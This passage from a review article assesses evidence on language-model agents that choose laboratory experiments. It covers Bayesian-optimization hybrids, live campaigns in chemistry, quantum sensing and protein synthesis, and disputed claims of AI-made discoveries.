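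Both results can be correct. Centaur's designers gave it about 335 trials, while the reaction tasks allowed 40. CMA-ES runs alone for the first ten trials, which leaves the language model about nine turns in a 40-trial campaign. CMA-ES also needs many results before its sampling distribution becomes useful. Centaur may suit long campaigns and fail in short ones, but nobody has run it and Sara on the same task across a range of budgets.

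LABO's main statistical baseline was a plain Gaussian process with random starting points. A package such as Ax has better defaults, and how LABO compares with it is unknown. LABO discloses that several of its authors work for the laboratory that develops Intern-S1. However, the method worked about as well with models from two other developers, Qwen and DeepSeek.

### When the knowledge is wrong

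A hybrid that follows its language model into the wrong region can do worse than an optimizer with no knowledge. The usual safeguard is to let the prior count for less as data accumulate. πBO, a method for using a human expert's beliefs that applies equally to a model's, multiplies the acquisition function by a weight:

score = acquisition value × π(x)^(β ÷ n)

Here π(x) is how likely the expert thinks it is that x is the best candidate, n is the number of experiments so far, and β sets how long the expert's belief keeps influencing the scores. Suppose an expert considers one region 100 times as likely as another, and β is 10. After 10 experiments, the favored region's scores are multiplied by 100 relative to the other's. The multiplier falls to 10 after 20 experiments, about 3 after 40, and 1.6 after 100. With enough experiments, the data outweigh the expert's belief, even if it was wrong.

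Short campaigns get less protection from a mistaken belief, which would still triple the scores in the wrong region at the end of a 40-experiment campaign. The weight also fades at the same speed whether the belief is right or wrong, because it depends only on the number of experiments. One version of LLINBO, a hybrid that alternates between proposals from a language model and a Gaussian process, has a similar property because its switching schedule is fixed in advance. A smaller β limits the damage from a mistaken belief but also reduces the benefit of a correct one.

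BORA's trust score depends on evidence rather than the number of experiments, so bad suggestions reduce the model's influence. But if the model intervenes only a few times in a campaign, the score is based on a few noisy results, and one unlucky measurement can lower it even when the advice was good.

LABO's gate is meant to send more candidates to the laboratory when the language model is unreliable, but it responds to the model's errors only indirectly. In a Gaussian process with fixed settings, the uncertainty at a point depends on where measurements were taken, not on their results, so even large errors by the language model don't raise σ_δ by themselves. σ_δ grows only when the program refits the settings and finds that the errors are large, which takes several paired measurements.

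Chen and colleagues also proved a limit on LABO's total regret that holds even if the model's predictions are poor. The proof assumes that real results equal a scaled prediction plus an error, and that both parts vary smoothly. The limit describes long-run behavior and leaves its constants unspecified, so it can't be used to estimate how much a campaign of 60 experiments would lose if the predictions were misleading. Hur and Lee mention a similar guarantee for LGBO, a 2026 method that shifts the surrogate's predictions toward regions the language model prefers.

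Far fewer papers test bad advice than offer guarantees against it. The closest tests use random numbers in LABO and random centres in LLMNN, but random advice is useless rather than misleading. Misleading advice pulls every campaign in the same wrong direction, as X-Phos's reputation did when GPT-5.4 searched for a ligand. Brunzema and colleagues tested Sara only with descriptions that conveyed real knowledge of the task.

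Their reaction tasks would make such a test easy. The Suzuki description mentions a mixture of water and an organic solvent, while the Grignard description calls for a water-free solvent. Giving the agent the Grignard description while it optimizes the Suzuki formula would show how many of its 40 experiments it wastes before it relies on the surrogate instead of the description.

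## Campaigns in working laboratories

Brunzema and colleagues tested Sara on reactions that existed only as formulas, and replayed campaigns look up their yields in finished tables. Neither kind of test includes the problems of real instruments, such as a lamp that moves or a stock solution that clogs, which leave the agent with a wrong number or none. Since 2023 several groups have connected language models to real instruments. Their reports contain good evidence of how agents handle such problems, but little evidence that agents choose better experiments than other methods do.

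### From one reaction to a five-day campaign

Coscientist, the GPT-4 system that Boiko and colleagues described in 2023, was the first widely known example of a language model running laboratory experiments. People gave it some reagents and a liquid-handling robot and asked it to run two standard reactions that join carbon atoms. The agent looked up conditions, calculated volumes and wrote the robot's code. When the code misused a heating module, the agent read the manual and corrected the code. Both products formed, though people carried the plates between instruments. The agent only had to find conditions that worked, not the best ones. Boiko and colleagues also compared it with Bayesian optimization, using published yields rather than the robot.

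By September 2026, an agent could supervise a search lasting days. Möller and colleagues connected La Agente Óptima, in which a language model supervises a Bayesian optimizer, to a robotic platform that runs reactions in continuous flow. They used it to optimize a light-driven reaction that attaches a trifluoromethyl group.

People chose the reaction, the available reagents and the ranges. The agent defined seven variables, picked six varied starting experiments and wrote a "green score" that penalized heavy use of reagents and light. The optimizer then chose 14 experiments to improve both the yield and the green score. When the operator then asked for yield alone, the agent reused the earlier results in a new search of three experiments. The best yield was 30.0% in the starting experiments, 48.5% in the optimizer's first search and 58.8% in the second.

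The team compared this with a human-directed campaign on the same reaction and platform, which also used Bayesian optimization.

| | Agent's campaign | Human-directed campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 23 | 50 |
| Best yield | 58.8% | 70.9% |
| Best yield for the same spending on materials | 58.8% | 63.9% |
| Experiments with no product | 2 | 27 |

Although the language model cost more than the chemistry, the agent's campaign cost 13% less overall, mostly because it stopped after 23 experiments. For the same spending on materials, the human-directed campaign was five points ahead. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, which had used 20 of its 23 experiments to pursue a goal that traded yield against reagents. Because both campaigns used a Bayesian optimizer, the results compare two ways of supervising a search rather than a language model's choices with an optimizer's.

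The campaign also involved an operator, who sent 69 messages over 128 hours. The platform was in use for 34 of those hours.

### Faulty readings

Möller and colleagues also gave the agent a simpler task, finding a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets meet a surface at an angle of 65°. The agent chose two starting mixtures from the literature and wrote the program that ran the search, and a person approved each stage. The program recorded any failed test as 180°, the worst possible value.

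One suggested mixture contained 60% ethanol, which the robot couldn't prepare. The program entered 180° for it, so the surrogate model predicted very poor results at high ethanol, and the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20%. With the operator's approval, the agent lowered the ethanol limit to 50%. Two mixtures with 30% to 36% ethanol, close to the best found so far, then gave no reading, and the program entered 180° for those as well. A person found that the backlight had shifted slightly, so the software could no longer find the edge of the droplet.

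Without being told about the light, the agent reviewed the results and worked out that the program it had written was treating missing data as bad data. It proposed a new search that kept the 18 valid results and repeated failed measurements. The new search reached 68.1°. With one experiment left, the agent tried the most ethanol the robot could manage and got 67.8°, the best result of the 27 evaluations. The false readings had therefore driven the search away from the region containing the best mixture.

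The agent did better in the flow campaign, where it had access to the raw data. The first experiment returned a yield of exactly zero, which could mean a failed reaction or a failed measurement. When the operator asked, the agent examined the spectrum, found a strong signal from another compound and nothing where the product should be, and concluded that the yield really was zero.

An agent can also find a fault without a person's help. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026) describe a laboratory at the Institute of Science Tokyo where several agents work together to study defects in diamond. The defects' electron spins respond to microwave pulses, and the light the defects give off reveals the state of the spins. People built the apparatus, described it to the agents and set limits on voltage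 and power. The agents chose the question, derived an answer, designed the test and ran it. GPT-6 acted as principal investigator, and Claude Fable 5 operated the instrument.

Choosing a question took about 30 hours, during which the principal investigator rejected 75 proposals. The agents kept returning to the same ideas, and 52 of the first 56 fresh proposals belonged to a few families of rejected ideas. A manager agent then listed those families and told the proposing agents to avoid them. The next nine proposals explored seven new directions. Agents in machine-learning research also tended to converge, and a short instruction was enough to spread them out.

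They settled on the question of how many calibration measurements one needs to predict the spins' response to any sequence of up to L pulses that differ only in phase. The principal investigator proved that the answer is L² + 1, which is ten for three pulses. To test this, the agents would measure ten short sequences, predict four others and then measure those four. The principal investigator rejected the first design because ordinary interpolation would have predicted the same four results, so agreement would not have tested the theory. In the revised design, the theory and two interpolation rules gave different predictions.

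The first full run met all ten accuracy criteria, which the principal investigator had fixed in advance. But it failed two control checks, which tested whether shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount left the signal unchanged, as it should. The signal had risen by 7.6% during the morning and jumped another 2.9% at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights. Because the experiment alternated between two programs every ten minutes, the programs sampled this drift at different times.

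A control failed, so the principal investigator agent ruled the run inconclusive, as the rules it had written in advance required. The agents then changed the procedure but kept the criteria. The first pilot run failed and the second passed. The final run took six hours, followed a randomized order and met all the criteria. It measured 40.0 ± 0.4 for the quantity on which the theories disagreed. The calibration law had predicted 39.7 ± 1.3, and both interpolation rules had predicted zero.

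Here too the agents repaired a fault they had partly introduced. Their original plan used randomized 66-second cycles, which would have been much less exposed to slow drift, but the manager and the principal investigator replaced it with the ten-minute schedule. The study is still strong evidence that agents can reject a result that agrees with their own theory. It provides little evidence about search, because the experiment compared rules for predicting the signal, not ways of choosing what to measure.

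Slow drift in the equipment also limited precision, more than the sensor did, in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), where an agent used diamond defects to detect signals from hydrogen nuclei. A person set the goal, and the agent ran 151 experiments in 20.8 hours without supervision. It found the signal after 61 minutes and 12 minutes later had confirmed, with a control, that detection depended on a step that strengthens the sample's signal. In *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent*, Bauer, Whalen and colleagues (2026) gave an agent brief instructions and let it plan and run measurements on cooled semiconductor devices for up to six days.

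### Thirty thousand protein recipes

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran by far the largest campaign, which studied cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in a tube using lysate, the liquid contents of broken-open bacteria. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 design recipes to make a fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible. A robotic laboratory tested the recipes on plates that each held four copies of 78 recipes. People had fixed the number of copies, so GPT-5 never had to choose between repeating a measurement and trying something new.

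In six rounds over six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates with 29,527 different recipes. Smith and colleagues also report a larger total of 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best published one, and made 27% more protein per litre. People made many changes during the campaign.

| Round | Recipes | What people changed |
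|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,502 | Adjusted stock solutions to make the readings more consistent |
| 2 | 1,656 | No major change |
| 3 | 3,586 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 4 | 3,211 | New DNA template, better lysate, web access, data-analysis tools, more measurements and the rival recipe |
| 5 | 4,244 | No major change |
| 6 | 7,809 | Chose among GPT-5's designs with a rubric that experts wrote |

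Performance jumped in round 4, but nearly everything changed at once in that round, so it is impossible to tell how much of the jump came from GPT-5's choices. The improvement over the published recipe is similarly hard to attribute, because lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of that recipe's cost and GPT-5 did not control the amount of either. Ginkgo's staff wrote the standard protocol, which used 25% lysate, compared with 30% in the published recipe, and a little over half as much DNA.

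By a rough calculation, the smaller amounts of lysate and DNA account for about $330 of the $393 saved per litre of reaction. The published recipe cost $1,676 per litre, while GPT-5's best recipe made 3.04 grams per litre at $422 per gram, or about $1,283 per litre. GPT-5 still deserves part of the credit, since using less lysate would normally lower the yield and its recipes raised it, though the new lysate and DNA template may have helped with that too. Smith and colleagues took the $698 figure from the other group's paper and didn't remake the recipe in their own laboratory.

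GPT-5's prior knowledge did show in its requests for ingredients. Before it had seen the rival paper, it suggested replacing an expensive group of ingredients with cheaper precursors, along with ribose and potassium phosphate. These were central to the savings in that paper. People bought what they could, and several of the requested ingredients ended up in the best recipes.

Only two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose. People found both flaws after the plates had run, and they tightened the automatic checks after the first.

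The campaign did not include a Bayesian optimizer or random search for comparison, although adding one would have been easy. Reserving eight of the 78 recipes on each plate for a conventional optimizer would have given it nearly 4,000 tests under identical conditions.

### An agent against a team of chemists

No published trial appears to have compared an agent with a Bayesian optimizer on the same instruments with equal budgets. The closest is a July 2026 trial from the University of Liverpool, which compared an agent with a team of chemists. Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, looked for mixtures that produce hydrogen from water under light. The robot could combine 25 ingredients, including 12 inorganic semiconductors, four organic ones, surfactants, acid and a platinum salt.

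The chemists and the language model each had 160 experiments. The chemists tried more varied mixtures and found a catalyst that was more active on average than the best from either of the model's two runs. The model concentrated on a narrow group of mixtures, as language models did in many of the replayed and simulated searches. It also made reasoning errors that went unnoticed until people checked its work. However, the model needed only about one hour of reasoning, compared with 34.7 person-hours for the chemists, and ran experiments at twice their rate.

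This is better evidence than any of the single campaigns, because both sides had the same equipment and the same number of tests. But there was only one team of chemists and two runs of the model, so a lucky find on either side could have changed the result. And if the model works twice as fast, a laboratory might care more about results per week than per experiment. With equal time instead of equal tests, the model could have run about 320 tests.

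The same group had been more encouraging about language models a few months earlier. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that hybrids of language models and Bayesian optimization beat Bayesian optimization alone on benchmark problems. Language models working alone did best when they chose one experiment at a time.

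Two other live campaigns show why the choice of comparison matters. Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning*, used their 2023 language-model surrogate to search for real catalysts. It came close to the highest yield that chemical equilibrium allows in six rounds of one search and ten of another, but they compared it with a Gaussian process only on benchmarks. In *A closed-loop AI framework for hypothesis-driven and interpretable materials design* (2025), a language model guided the synthesis of layered perovskites, a family of crystals, through 30 compositions in five rounds. People picked the first six compositions at random, and the best was already 90.4% pure, which left the model less than ten points to gain on the best result. The third-best was only 59.5% pure, so the model had more room to show that it could find good compositions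 reliably.

### Discovery or knowledge already held

Researchers can measure an agent's contribution to an optimization by the resulting yield or cost. Its contribution to a discovery is harder to measure, because they have to establish that the result is new and that the agent found it.

Google's Co-Scientist, a group of Gemini agents, relied on knowledge more than search in its clearest laboratory success. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., 2026) reports that the system adapted growth recipes to a laboratory's equipment within minutes. The laboratory then grew single layers of three semiconductors, molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide, each at the first attempt. Materials scientists have published many recipes for all three. The result is useful to laboratories that would otherwise spend weeks adjusting a furnace,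 but an agent that succeeds at once has no feedback to learn from and no reason to explore. Even if the team tried no other materials, three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

Co-Scientist also designed a safer route to MXenes, a class of layered metal carbides and nitrides. The reactor made a layered material that resembles a known MXene, but its atomic structure is still unconfirmed. Caution is sensible given the earlier case of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. The lab reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials within days, but a correction followed after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*).

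Some tests guard against recall by using unpublished data, which a model can't have memorized. Co-Scientist predicted how engineered bacteria would spread across a surface at different doses of a chemical, and its predictions matched unpublished measurements. However, it may well have learned how such bacteria generally behave.

*AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that combines language models and automated reasoning with the laboratory robot Eve. The researchers deliberately gave it a large body of existing knowledge, including the genome and metabolism of brewer's yeast and earlier studies. The system looked for open questions, recommended experiments and revised its conclusions after seeing the results. People still set the research priorities, judged what mattered and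 provided ethical oversight. The article doesn't report the number of experiments or compare the system with another way of choosing them, so it is evidence that the system can carry out this cycle, but not of how well it chooses experiments.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes, but its function was still unknown in early October. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the discovery's novelty. He called it "essentially the same finding" as work that the Copenhagen team had not yet published. The team had shared that work with Claude while using the model.

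Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them, according to The New York Times (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the agents' search more than Anthropic suggested.

If Anthropic's reply is correct, two explanations remain, and the finding fits both. The agents may have found the system independently, which is quite possible because any group searching public DNA databases can see the same sequences. Or someone who knew where to look may have guided them toward it, in which case their search was much smaller than the size of the databases suggests.

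The tests that separate memory from learning in replayed campaigns don't transfer easily to this case. Researchers can hide a ligand's name, but a DNA search depends on the sequences that would need to be hidden. They could publish every instruction that people gave the agents and repeat the search with new agents that receive only the first instruction. If several independent runs arrived at the same enzyme system, human guidance during the search probably would not explain the result. The test would need a model released before the finding became public.

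### What a case report can show

The diamond study is a single success, but that is enough to show that agents can catch a drifting signal and discard a favorable result. A benchmark built from a table of completed results could not have shown this. Reports from working laboratories are also the best source on errors, because they record faults that nobody would have thought to simulate, such as a ceiling light or a displaced backlight.

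A single campaign can't show that an agent is better than another method, because the outcome depends so much on luck. Suppose the final yield has a standard deviation of five points when a laboratory repeats a campaign with the same method. The laboratory would need about 16 campaigns with each of two methods to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points between them at the usual 5% significance level. On the flow platform, where a 23-experiment campaign took 34 hours of machine time, those 32 campaigns would take about 45 days of continuous running. This is why replays, despite their faults, remain the main evidence on which method searches better.

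Comparing a campaign with an earlier result avoids this cost, but the two may differ in other ways. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed small proteins that bind to chosen targets, and two outside firms made and tested the designs. On one target 40% of the designs worked, compared with 3.7% for human entrants in an earlier contest, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. Outside testing makes the 40% credible, but the comparison doesn't show that Claude designs ten times better than people, because the contest entrants worked earlier and may have had weaker design software. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports the company's estimate that 10% to 15% is typical in the field today, which makes the advantage about three- or fourfold. A fair trial would give specialists and Claude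 the same software and the same number of designs to test.

Case reports also leave the rate of failure unknown. If 20 laboratories each ran a campaign with a one-in-five chance of success, about four would succeed, and the chance of at least one success would be 99%. If only the successful laboratories published, readers would see four working systems and no failures. A single laboratory can also run several campaigns and publish only the successful ones. The diamond agents' instructions excluded ideas from earlier projects, so the published study was apparently one of several. Laboratories could fix this with little effort by registering each campaign's goal, budget and stopping rule before it starts, and then reporting every campaign. The diamond agents did something similar within their own study by fixing their criteria before looking at the results.
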